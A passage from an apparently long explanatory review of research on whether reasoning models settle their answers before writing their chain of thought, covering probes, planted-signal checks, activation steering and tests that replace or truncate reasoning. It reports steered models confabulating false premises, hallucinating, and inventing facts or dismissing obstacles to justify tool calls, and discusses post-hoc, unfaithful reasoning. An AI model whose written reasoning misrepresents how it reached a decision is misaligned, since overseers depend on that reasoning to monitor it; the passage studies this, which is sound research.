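Han and colleagues also report negative results from before the reasoning. Their probe did no better than chance at the DecisionDepth prompt (0.178 against 0.180). To check whether the probe was too small, they trained four probes of increasing size on activations from before the reasoning, averaged over several lines of the puzzle. The largest was a neural network with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 for the smallest probe to 0.959 for the largest, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193. The larger probes had memorised more of the training puzzles without learning to read the answer from the activations or to solve the puzzles.

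On MMLU, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer with an accuracy of 0.266, compared with 0.250 for guessing and 0.276 for always choosing the most common option. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.013, so the true accuracy could be as high as 0.29.

A probe's failure to find an answer is informative only if the probe would have found one that was there. To test this, researchers can plant an answer by adding a known signal to the activations, then retrain the probe and check whether it finds the answer. Han and colleagues first represented each MMLU option by a vector for its text, but the probe couldn't reliably find even planted answers, perhaps because the options were too similar in meaning. They recorded that attempt as uninformative and gave each option position its own fixed vector instead. With these vectors, the probe found the planted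 answer every time when the signal was at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that strength. They tested the probe on the real activations only after this check.

They ran a similar check inside the reasoning on DecisionDepth. With a planted signal at full strength, the probe found Qwen3.5-4B's final answer 97.5% of the time. This fell to 31.7% at a tenth of full strength, 24.9% at 3% of full strength, and 22.1% with no planted signal. So if the model's activations had a signal in the planted form, it was probably weaker than the weakest one tested.

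Planting a known signal can also reveal that a test is too insensitive to support much of a conclusion. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a negative result about checkpoints saved during training. The researchers' test reliably detected a planted signal only once it was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data, so they draw no conclusion about weaker signals. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers measured how steeply a model's loss rises along various directions and found an exponent of 2 everywhere. A broken estimator might also have given 2 every time, so they had first planted a direction with an exponent of 4, which their method measured as 4.00.

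A planted signal shows only that the probe can find an answer in the form the researchers chose, and the model may store its answer differently. Sun and colleagues found that digits lay roughly on a circle in Gemma's activations. A linear probe that treated the digit as a quantity increasing in one direction failed at every layer, while a probe that measured the angle around the circle was about 92% accurate. Someone using only the linear probe might have concluded that the model's answer was missing.

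For this reason, a signal that the model produces itself makes a better control. Mendi and Bent trained a version of Qwen3-8B to decide at once, without reasoning, whether to speak. A probe on this version had an AUC of 0.997 at the same prompt position where their probe had found almost nothing in the reasoning model. Their method can therefore find a decision at the end of the prompt if the model has made one there, which makes the weak result for the reasoning model more convincing. However, fine-tuning may have made the decision unusually easy to read.

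A probe can also fail because its training went wrong. When Han and colleagues tried the attention probe on DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, training error fell for only 2 of the 12 probes for the next name. The next name was readable in this model, because a simpler probe had predicted it with an accuracy of 0.966 in the main experiment. The prompts and positions were not identical, but the failed probes are clearly not evidence that the information was missing. The researchers rightly calculated no accuracies from them.

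### Why the MMLU results disagree

Han and colleagues detected no answer at the end of the prompt on MMLU, while Boppana and colleagues could predict many final answers there. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Han and colleagues | Boppana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | One with at most 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) and GPT-OSS 120B |
| **Position** | The end of the prompt only | Every token up to the point of prediction |
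| **Layer** | A single layer | The best of all layers |
| **Probe** | Small probe that matches activations to option positions | Attention probe |
| **Result before reasoning** | 26.6%, where chance is 25% | Well above chance of 28% |

Model size, token position and the number of layers tried could each affect the probe's score. A larger model probably recalls more of the answers. A probe at the last token would miss an answer that the model had stored only at an earlier one. Trying every layer gives the probe more chances to find an answer.

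One comparison suggests that a probe's accuracy depends on how many tokens it can read. Han and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both studied the same 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, on the same version of MMLU. Han and colleagues' attention probe could read only the most recent 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its accuracy was 29.4%, while always guessing the most common letter would have scored 26.7%. Boppana and colleagues' probe could read all the text so far and averaged 64.5% over the whole chain of thought. Its accuracy stayed roughly level at first and rose late, so it must have been well above 29.4% at the same point. The comparison is imperfect because Han and colleagues excluded the third of the questions on which the model hadn't finished within 4,096 tokens. They also draw no conclusions from this experiment because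 one of its controls failed, although that control concerned the next letter, not the final answer.

The disagreement would be fairly easy to resolve on a single model. At every layer, researchers could train an attention probe on the whole prompt and another kind of probe on the last token alone, and plant signals of the same strength for both. If only the attention probe succeeded, the early answer would be present in the model's activations but not yet at the last token. If both probes failed on a small model and succeeded on a large one, the difference would come from the knowledge stored in the models.

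## Testing whether the early answer causes the final one

A probe could predict a model's answers perfectly even if the early answer had no effect on them. Suppose that by the colon, the model's activations encode that "Mbappé" and "studs up" often occur together, and the probe detects this association. The model then writes down the player's sport and the sport the phrase belongs to, compares them and answers (B), without using the association. The probe still predicts the answer because the association and the written facts both come from the question. Kyle Cox's 2025 post compares this case to an excellent maths student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight but still derives it, and hands in the derived answer.

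A probe may also read information that can't be used to change what the model does. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends. Linear probes could predict whether the model would end with a correct solution, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. But adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't consistently help the model solve more puzzles. Even vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely didn't reliably help. This would be more surprising if the probes had predicted the answer itself, because a signal that the search is going well doesn't contain the next move.

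To find out whether an early answer has any effect, researchers have to change it and see what the model does next.

### How activation steering works

The usual method is activation steering. Researchers take the probe direction w, multiply it by a number α, and add the result to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". In the earlier invented example, w was (3, −1), and the model answered "yes" to a test question with activations (4, 5). If α is −1, those activations become (1, 6), the same as those of one of the "no" questions, and the weighted sum x · w falls from 7 to −3. The layers above then process the edited vector as if the model had computed it.

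Cox and colleagues added the vector at each token the model generated. They used questions that the model had originally answered correctly and always pushed it towards the wrong answer. Kyle Cox explains in the post that it may be easier to push a mistaken model towards the truth than to push a correct model away from it. They counted flips, meaning questions on which the final answer changed, and repeated the experiment with increasing values of α.

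Any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model, so they also steered with a vector of the same length at right angles to the probe direction. In the example, adding such a vector, (1, 3), to (4, 5) gives (5, 8), which leaves x · w at 7. If steering along the probe direction flips many more answers than this control does, the size of the change can't fully explain the effect.

### What steering did to the answers

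The probe direction flipped more answers than the control in every model and on every task, and the difference was substantial for most combinations of model and task. It was largest in the two biggest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because the control was less effective in them, not because the probe direction was unusually effective. Larger models are apparently less affected by arbitrary changes to their activations, so general disruption could account for more of the flips in the smaller models.

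The control also flipped many answers, and its flip rate generally levelled off near 50% as the push grew stronger. We should expect this if a strong push in any direction stops the model from reasoning properly. Suppose the vector makes the model guess on 60% of the questions and leaves the rest unaffected. The model originally answered every question correctly, and a random guess between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time, so about 30% of the answers flip. If the model guesses on every question, about 50% flip. The rate is also 50% if the model says "yes" to everything and half of the original answers were "no".

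A flip rate of, say, 45% is therefore weak evidence by itself and has to be compared with the control at the same steering strength. Researchers also can't keep increasing α until the answer is sure to flip. Strong steering produced so many replies without a recognisable answer that Cox and colleagues had to end most of their experiments early.

Steering with a random direction controls for the size of the vector but not its meaning. A random direction probably doesn't correspond to any concept, whereas a direction for doubt or disapproval might flip many answers without representing an early answer. A stricter control would be to steer the sports questions with the probe direction for social norms.

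Steering flipped few answers on any task in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, and the probe direction did no better than the control. This was true even for anachronisms, where the probe predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has made the model's final answer depend more on its written reasoning.

The model's architecture could also explain the failure on anachronisms. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded it from their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different steering technique. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that the early answer has no influence in reasoning models generally.

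### How steered models justified wrong answers

A steered model that gives a wrong answer still writes out its reasoning. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether this reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed from them. They used three labels for the faulty cases:

- **Confabulation** is a false premise with a conclusion that follows from it. One question said that Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada and that Mel finished above Ada, and asked whether Ada could have finished first. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered towards "yes", wrote that Ada had finished above Mel. This reverses the clue, but if it were true, Ada would have won.
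- **Non-entailment** is true premises with a conclusion that doesn't follow. Gemma 2 2B repeated from a description that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.
- **Hallucination** is a false premise with a conclusion that doesn't follow either. Asked whether it is appropriate to wish that you were disabled, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote a rambling passage that included the made-up word "choyevness", then answered "yes".

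To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it relabel 200 randomly chosen cases. It gave the same label 81.5% of the time, compared with about 41% expected from assigning labels at random in the same proportions. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because the judge could make the same mistake both times.

In the first run, the judge labelled 108 of the 200 cases as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound reasoning, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. The confabulation and non-entailment labels were less stable than the overall figure suggests. Only about 72% of the cases given either label in the first run kept it in the second, and all the rest became hallucination.

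Kyle Cox found a different mix in an earlier post. Of 69 steered replies from Gemma 2 9B about sports, GPT-4 classed 34 as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation, which leaves at most four hallucinations. The later sample includes smaller models, harder tasks and a range of steering strengths. In that sample, hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger, and was especially common on logical deduction.

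### What the faulty reasoning can tell us

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model can still reason, because it has to choose a false premise that supports the wrong answer. They also argue that non-entailment shows that the answer bypasses the text, because the conclusion changes while the stated facts remain correct.

The argument from confabulation works for some of the flips. A model that had stopped reasoning altogether would be unlikely to produce the golf example. But more than half of the 200 cases were hallucinations, which we would expect from a disrupted model. Both kinds of case can occur in the same experiment, so a few coherent confabulations don't show what caused the other flips.

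The argument from non-entailment has a more basic problem, which is that the researchers were still adding the vector when the model wrote its answer. After Gemma wrote that limes were the cheapest, the vector could have pushed it directly towards "implausible". Gemma would then have written true premises followed by the wrong conclusion, even if nothing it computed before its reasoning influenced the answer.

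Some of the probe directions lie close to words such as "impossible" and "unacceptable". Adding "impossible" to the activations just before a model gives its verdict could change the verdict in much the same way as adding the word to its text. Such a change would show that the model can use the concept when it answers, but not that it normally carries an answer forward from the colon.

Kyle Cox considered whether a steered model that seems to confabulate is instead reasoning honestly from false beliefs about sport, which the steering has corrupted. He argues that this is unlikely when the steering is towards "plausible", because the athlete's sport and the action's sport have to match. To make "LeBron James took a penalty kick" plausible, for example, the model could believe that James is a soccer player or that penalty kicks are part of basketball, but random errors would rarely produce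 a match.

The post's examples suggest a simpler way a confabulation could arise. In one, the steered model wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player, which is true, and then that scoring a bicycle kick is common in basketball. The other two confabulations quoted in the post also give the player's real sport first and then a false claim about the action. The player's sport was already in the text when the model named a sport for the action, so a push towards "plausible" at that token might have been enough to make it repeat the player's sport, without planning the excuse in advance. Three examples can't establish that this is the usual pattern, but researchers could count how often the false claim comes second.

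### Stopping the steering before the answer

One test is to stop adding the vector before the model answers. If the flips disappear, the vector was changing the answer directly. If they remain, the vector must have acted earlier, but possibly by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it. To test the early answer itself, researchers should edit only the activations at the colon and let the model generate the rest without further intervention.

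They would also need to separate two routes from the colon to the answer. The edit could change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. Or attention could carry the edited information from the colon straight to the answer, whatever the text in between. Comparing four conditions would tell these apart:

| Where the vector is added | Reasoning | What a flip would show |
|---|---|---|
| The colon only | The model writes it after the edit | The early answer influences the final one by some route |
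| The colon only | The original text, held fixed | The influence can bypass the text |
| Nowhere | The text written after the edit at the colon, given to the unedited model | The influence can pass through the text |
| The answer tokens only | The original text, held fixed | The vector can push the answer directly |

In the third row, the unedited model has to process the text from the start. During normal generation, a model stores what it computed at earlier tokens and reuses it later, so switching off the vector would leave the edited activations in place.

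In the arithmetic patching experiment described earlier, Kudo and colleagues (2024) found that their edits changed the answer when the model wrote new reasoning but not when it had to continue from the original text. Running the same comparison on questions about sports or anachronisms would show whether the result also holds for everyday judgements.

The necessary edits are simple. *REACT* (2026) describes a method that adds a vector at one token early in the reasoning, at layer 20 of an 8-billion-parameter model, and edits no later position. Any effect on the answer must arise as the model continues normally from that point. Moving the edit to the end of the prompt would give the case in the first row of the table.

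According to *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, steering with the direction that marks an option as correct makes models confabulate reasoning for that option. The activations just after each option in the prompt encode whether it is correct, so researchers could edit them there, before the reasoning starts, without editing activations at any generated token. The study found that post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step maths.

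A negative result from editing only the activations at the colon would be harder to interpret, because the model may also have stored its answer at other tokens in the prompt and could recover it from there. Researchers would have to edit the activations at those tokens too before concluding that the early answer has no effect.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether an early decision affects a model's action rather than its final answer. They gave the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and usually a list of tools, such as a weather lookup function. Each model could call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it couldn't help.

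The requests came from two benchmarks. When2Call has 3,652 multiple-choice examples, and a tool call is the right action in about 57% of them. The researchers made the other from two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with requests that the tools can handle and one with requests they can't. The researchers trained logistic regression probes at several layers and positions to predict whether the model would call a tool.

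Before the first word of reasoning, the best probe's AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped noticeably about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated predictions that each chose a tool call 57% of the time would agree about 51% of the time.

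So the early reading is informative, but up to a fifth of the decisions seem to change during the reasoning. Some of these apparent changes may be errors by the early probe. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS 20B, which the researchers probed but did not steer.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because the reasoning introduces uncertainty. But the decision may still be present and just harder to read in the middle of the text, as the answer seemed to be for the linear probes on DeepSeek-R1, so the dip alone doesn't show that the model has become less decided.

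The researchers don't compare their probes with a classifier trained on the prompt text, which could do well on these benchmarks. Some When2Call examples include no tools, so the model can't sensibly call one. In BFCL, solvable and unsolvable requests come from different collections and may differ in style. A probe could use these cues before the model had decided anything. The steering experiments are therefore more important evidence than the high AUCs.

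### Steering the tool decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations before "no tool" decisions from the average before tool calls. Adding this vector should encourage a tool call, and subtracting it should discourage one. They tried three strengths on 100 held-out examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the greatest strength.

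| Model and benchmark | Towards a tool call | Away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, no reasoning | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, no reasoning | 27% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The highest figure, 79%, is well above the 50% that random guessing would produce. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, because a control vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation norms, flipped none of the decisions. This control is stricter than a random direction in one respect, because it represents a real distinction between two answers.

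However, the results vary widely. For GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, steering away from a tool call flipped 9% to 11% of decisions at all three strengths. The researchers used larger multipliers for this model on BFCL because its activations there were much larger, so its results on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

Qwen3-4B was generally easier to steer when it reasoned first. If the early decision alone determined the action, leaving out the reasoning should make little difference. Perhaps the vector changes the reasoning, which then makes the new action more likely. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Sparks of Rationality* that steering models with vectors for emotions such as fear often has only a superficial effect on their choices when they don't reason first. But reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on, and the vector may not fit the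 model's activations as well when reasoning is switched off.

### Longer reasoning and invented reasons

Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call, its reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens on average in the examples where its decision flipped, and stayed at about 157 in the others. Pushes away from a tool call often lengthened the reasoning even when the decision didn't change. On the same benchmark, Qwen's reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens in the examples where such a push failed to flip the decision.

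In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the examples that flipped under steering had longer reasoning before steering than those that did not, although in one case the difference was tiny. Models may write more when a decision is close, and close decisions should be easier to flip. If so, steering mostly flipped close decisions. Longer reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on, which might explain the same pattern.

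One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", when the only available tool was `set_volume`. Without steering, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, the model again noted that the tool only changes the volume, but it concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

In another example, the user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool was available. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992. When steered away from the call, the model reasoned at length about whether the name of the state was also needed, then asked the user for more details. For a request about the weather in Quintana Roo, where the probe's probability was 1.00, steering led to similar reasoning about the location and made the reasoning 3.57 times as long, but the model still called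 the tool. The Pleasanton example shows that steering can change a decision even when the probe's prediction is nearly certain.

The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the changes in reasoning into six categories. The two models chose the same category in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the experiment. If both chose at random, they would agree in 1 of 6 cases, far below the observed rate. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the chance level as 1 in 36, which is the chance that both models pick one particular category.

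The model's reasoning differed greatly depending on the direction of steering. Across both models and benchmarks, the judges agreed on the category of 161 flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the model either invented facts to support the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it, as in the volume example. The judges also agreed on the category of 88 flips away from a tool call, but only four of these involved either behaviour. In most of the others, the model hesitated much more or changed its mind partway through.

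The task may explain this difference. If no tool fits the request, a model that calls one has no good reason to give, so it has to invent a reason or ignore the problem. A model that avoids a suitable tool can usually find some detail to question. We should therefore expect a model pushed into an unjustified action to invent reasons, whether the push came before the reasoning or during it.

### What the two studies leave open

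| | Cox and colleagues | Esakkiraja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | "Yes" or "no" to a question | Whether to call a tool |
| **Models that steering affected** | Five instruction-tuned models | Two reasoning models |
| **Tokens edited** | Every generated token | The prompt and every generated token |
| **Control** | Vector at right angles to the probe direction | Vector from an unrelated true-or-false task |
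| **Flips from the control** | Up to about 50% | None |

The tool-calling results show that steering can still change a model's decisions after it has been trained to reason at length, so the failure on GPT-OSS 20B can't be explained by its being a reasoning model alone. But choosing whether to call a tool is different from judging a sentence, and no reasoning model in these studies has both an easily readable early answer to a question and a final answer that steering can change.

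Esakkiraja and colleagues have better evidence that their flips don't come from general disruption, but their experiment has the same timing problem as Cox and colleagues'. They calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning but added it throughout the prompt, the reasoning and the decision. In one example, the steered model suddenly wrote that it needed to use a weather function, although the request was for an application's name and version. It soon corrected itself and didn't call a tool. This suggests that the vector can put the idea of a tool call directly into the text as the model writes.

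In both studies, the directions found before the reasoning can influence a decision if researchers keep adding them while the model reasons and decides. Neither study shows how much the model's own early answer influences the decision when researchers add nothing later. Esakkiraja and colleagues add the vector both while the model reads the prompt and while it generates text. They could test the early answer's influence by adding the vector only while the model reads the prompt and counting how many of the 79% of decisions that flipped still do.

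## Measuring how often the reasoning changes the answer

To measure how often a model's own reasoning changes its answer, we need to know what the model would have answered if it had written different reasoning, or none. Steering experiments test whether researchers can push a model to a different answer, which doesn't tell us how often the model's own reasoning does so.

### Replacing the reasoning

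Lanham and colleagues introduced the basic tests in 2023, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They also replaced all of the reasoning with dots, which gave the model extra tokens to compute on but no content. This didn't raise its accuracy.

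On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed more than 60%. But reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, cutting the reasoning short changed more answers than on any other task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, from 42% to 43%. The model must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, or swapped one wrong answer for another.

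Cox and colleagues ran two similar tests on their five instruction-tuned models. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly after reasoning. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with "..." and had the model go straight to its answer. In the other, GPT-5 edited the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, changing as little as possible and never stating the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, first with the dots and then with the misleading reasoning.

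| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 / 52 | 2 / 10 | 10 / 28 | 2 / 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 / 70 | 0 / 18 | 52 / 54 | 20 / 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 14 / 62 | 2 / 12 | 32 / 16 | 0 / 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 / 78 | 0 / 38 | 16 / 38 | 0 / 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 / 78 | 0 / 14 | 10 / 42 | 10 / 36 |

The dots flipped at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 cases, and both exceptions were on the sports questions. The misleading reasoning flipped between 10% and 78% of them.

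### How an early answer can be open to revision

Anachronisms show the contrast most clearly. The models almost always kept their answers when the reasoning was removed, but changed most of them when the reasoning supported a different answer. These results are compatible if a model combines what it has computed from the question with information from the text.

Suppose the question alone gives answer (B) log-odds of +2, a probability of 88%, and the reasoning adds its own log-odds to this. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of (B)'s probability to the alternative's.) These numbers are invented, and real models may not combine evidence by simple addition.

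| Text before the answer | Log-odds from the text | Total | Probability of (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| The model's own reasoning | +3 | +5 | 99% |
| Misleading reasoning | −4 | −2 | 12% |

A probe could read the early answer in all three cases, and the model would usually give that answer after the dots, but contrary reasoning would still change it.

The prompts may also have encouraged the models to follow the misleading reasoning by giving them a pattern to continue, since the answers in the worked examples followed from the reasoning. The high flip rates therefore don't show how much the models rely on the reasoning they normally write.

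### Why the dots and the accuracy figures disagree

The dots flipped 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports. This is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy on those questions, which was 89.0% with reasoning and 77.8% without it. The model got 22.2% of the questions wrong without reasoning. Even if it got all of these right with reasoning, they would make up only 22.2 / 89.0, or about 25%, of the questions it got right with reasoning, which is about half the share that the dots flipped.

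Each flip rate comes from only 50 questions, so one flip changes it by two percentage points. But chance can't explain a gap this large, since the 95% confidence interval for 26 flips out of 50 is about 39% to 65%.

A more likely reason is that the two tests used different prompts. Cox and colleagues left the reasoning in the worked examples for the dots test but not for the accuracy test. They expected this to make the task easier, because the model could still learn from the examples' reasoning.

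On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B's results fit that expectation. It was 83.2% accurate with reasoning and 72.4% without, so at least 13% of the answers it got right with reasoning were wrong without it. The dots flipped none of the 50. If the true flip rate were 13%, the chance of seeing no flips would be about one in a thousand.

For Gemma 2 9B on sports, the dots seem to have made the task harder. Perhaps the model favored one option when the prompt had dots where the examples had reasoning. A model that called every sentence implausible would flip all its "plausible" answers, which might be about half of the total. This would fit the probe's high AUC, which doesn't depend on the model's threshold for choosing between the options. Counting the flips separately for each original answer would test this explanation.

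Qwen 2.5 1.5B's results also suggest that the dots do more than remove the reasoning. On sports, the dots flipped 32% of its answers, twice as many as the misleading reasoning did. With 50 questions per test, chance could just barely explain this difference.

The small samples also limit what we can conclude from the low rates. Ten flips out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%, and zero flips with a rate up to about 7%. The samples leave out every question that the model got wrong after reasoning, so they exclude any cases where reasoning changed a right answer to a wrong one.

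### Forcing an answer at once

Another method is to record the model's answer before it reasons and compare it with the answer it gives afterwards. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, did this for eight models on five multiple-choice datasets, including tests of common sense, law school admission questions and graduate-level science. The answer changed in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

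The instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their answers about equally often, but the reasoning models were more likely to change to the correct answer.

The 65% for the imitation models is harder to interpret. With four options, a model that guessed at random before reasoning would change its answer about 75% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that these models were much less certain than the others at the start, so many of their initial answers may have been close to guesses.

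The models may still have had an early answer. They learned from examples that contain long reasoning, so answering at once is unfamiliar to them. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answering did worse relative to probes in the smaller models of this family, and suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the reason. Some of the 65% could therefore come from difficulty giving an early answer when forced to.

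### A forecasting model that rarely changes its mind

Multiple-choice questions limit the answers a model can give. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended forecasts, such as where a court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. They used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. To force an answer without reasoning, they gave the model an empty reasoning block followed by the start of an answer. For each question, they compared ten forced answers with ten that the model gave after reasoning as usual.

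On the main test set of 302 questions, the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. On two other sets, it matched 64% and 56% of the time. The model's stated confidence barely depended on whether it had reasoned. On the main set, the rank correlation between its confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90.

Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the model must have switched to a different wrong answer.

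The model may have lacked the information it needed. Sarfati and colleagues found that when the model's forced answer was wrong, the correct answer was usually not among the candidates the model gave a high probability before reasoning. If nothing in the prompt or the model's memory indicates which court will hold the hearing, more reasoning is unlikely to help.

They also sorted the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over candidate answers. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 54% to 56% where the probability was most concentrated, from 35% to 39% in the middle, and from 9% to 13% where it was most spread out. The gain was four points in both the middle and last groups, although the researchers say that reasoning helps only in the middle one. About 100 questions per group is too few to distinguish the groups with much confidence.

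### How often would two reasoned answers agree?

A model that reasons twice about the same question can give two different answers, so the 67% match doesn't show that reasoning changed the answer to the other 33% of questions. We need to know how often a second reasoned answer would match the first before attributing the mismatches to the lack of reasoning.

Suppose that after reasoning about a question, a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new reasoned answer will match the most common one 60% of the time, but two reasoned answers will match each other only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If forced answers to questions like this matched the most common reasoned answer 60% of the time, they would match it as often as new reasoned answers do.

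Sarfati and colleagues report that, for a smaller forecaster with 8 billion parameters, an average of 66% of the reasoned answers to a question matched the most common one at a sampling temperature of 0.2. This fell to 30% at 2.0. The 67% for forced answers from the larger model is at least as high as all of these figures.

The comparison isn't exact, because the models and prompts differ, and the larger model may be more consistent. The researchers could easily compute the missing baseline from the ten reasoned answers they already have for each question, by comparing each answer with the most common one among the other nine. If those matched 90% of the time, reasoning would probably explain much of the gap between 67% and 90%. If they matched about 67% of the time, there would be no sign that reasoning had changed the answers beyond the variation between samples.

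The dots test has the same problem, because a few answers might have flipped even if the model had written new reasoning of its own.

### Following the answer through the reasoning

Comparing a model's first and last answers misses cases where it considers alternatives and returns to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. For instruction-tuned models, this probability stayed nearly flat on most tasks but changed more on graduate-level science questions. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it often changed even when the first and last answers were the same.

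For the models trained to imitate R1, the probability often jumped near the end of the reasoning, frequently at the last step. The researchers take this as a sign that the whole chain of thought was needed. However, the last step often states the answer, so the jump could occur just because the model can copy it. They could check this by removing any sentence that names the answer before measuring the probability.

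Boppana and colleagues also checked whether R1 expressed fewer doubts in the 215 chains of thought on MMLU where the probe was confident from start to finish. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the paragraphs in which R1 reconsidered something, expressed a sudden realisation or backtracked.

| Share of paragraphs with | Confident throughout | All others |
|---|---|---|
| A reconsideration | 1.5% | 3.3% |
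| A realisation | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Backtracking | 0.1% | 0.3% |

R1 reconsidered about half as often when the probe was confident throughout the response, which suggests that its expressions of doubt partly reflect real uncertainty. But a difference of about two to one is too small to support the abstract's claim that such turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. R1 also reconsidered in some responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%.

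If doubts in the text caused the answer to change, or a change in the answer caused the doubts, we might expect the two to occur close together. The researchers looked for turning points, where the model reconsiders, within ten paragraphs of a large shift in the probe's confidence, but the results were inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the turning points seemed to come before the shifts. The pattern also depended on how large a shift the researchers required and how many paragraphs they searched.

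In one example, the predicted answer clearly changed during the reasoning. The question was what `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3, for a tuple whose first entry is 'abcd'. This prints the first entry in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3, where `print` needs parentheses. At the start, the probe predicted option (B), which fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

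Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer. Such cases must be fairly rare on MMLU, since using the probe's answer as soon as it reached 95% confidence kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 80% of the tokens.

### When further reasoning stops mattering

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* describes a way to locate the point where the answer settles. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the increase at that sentence is

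Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase. For example, if the confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where it rises by 0.68.

For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the model settles suddenly. The definition alone doesn't show this, because a largest increase always exists. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, while GPT-OSS 20B reached it after 43% to 68%.

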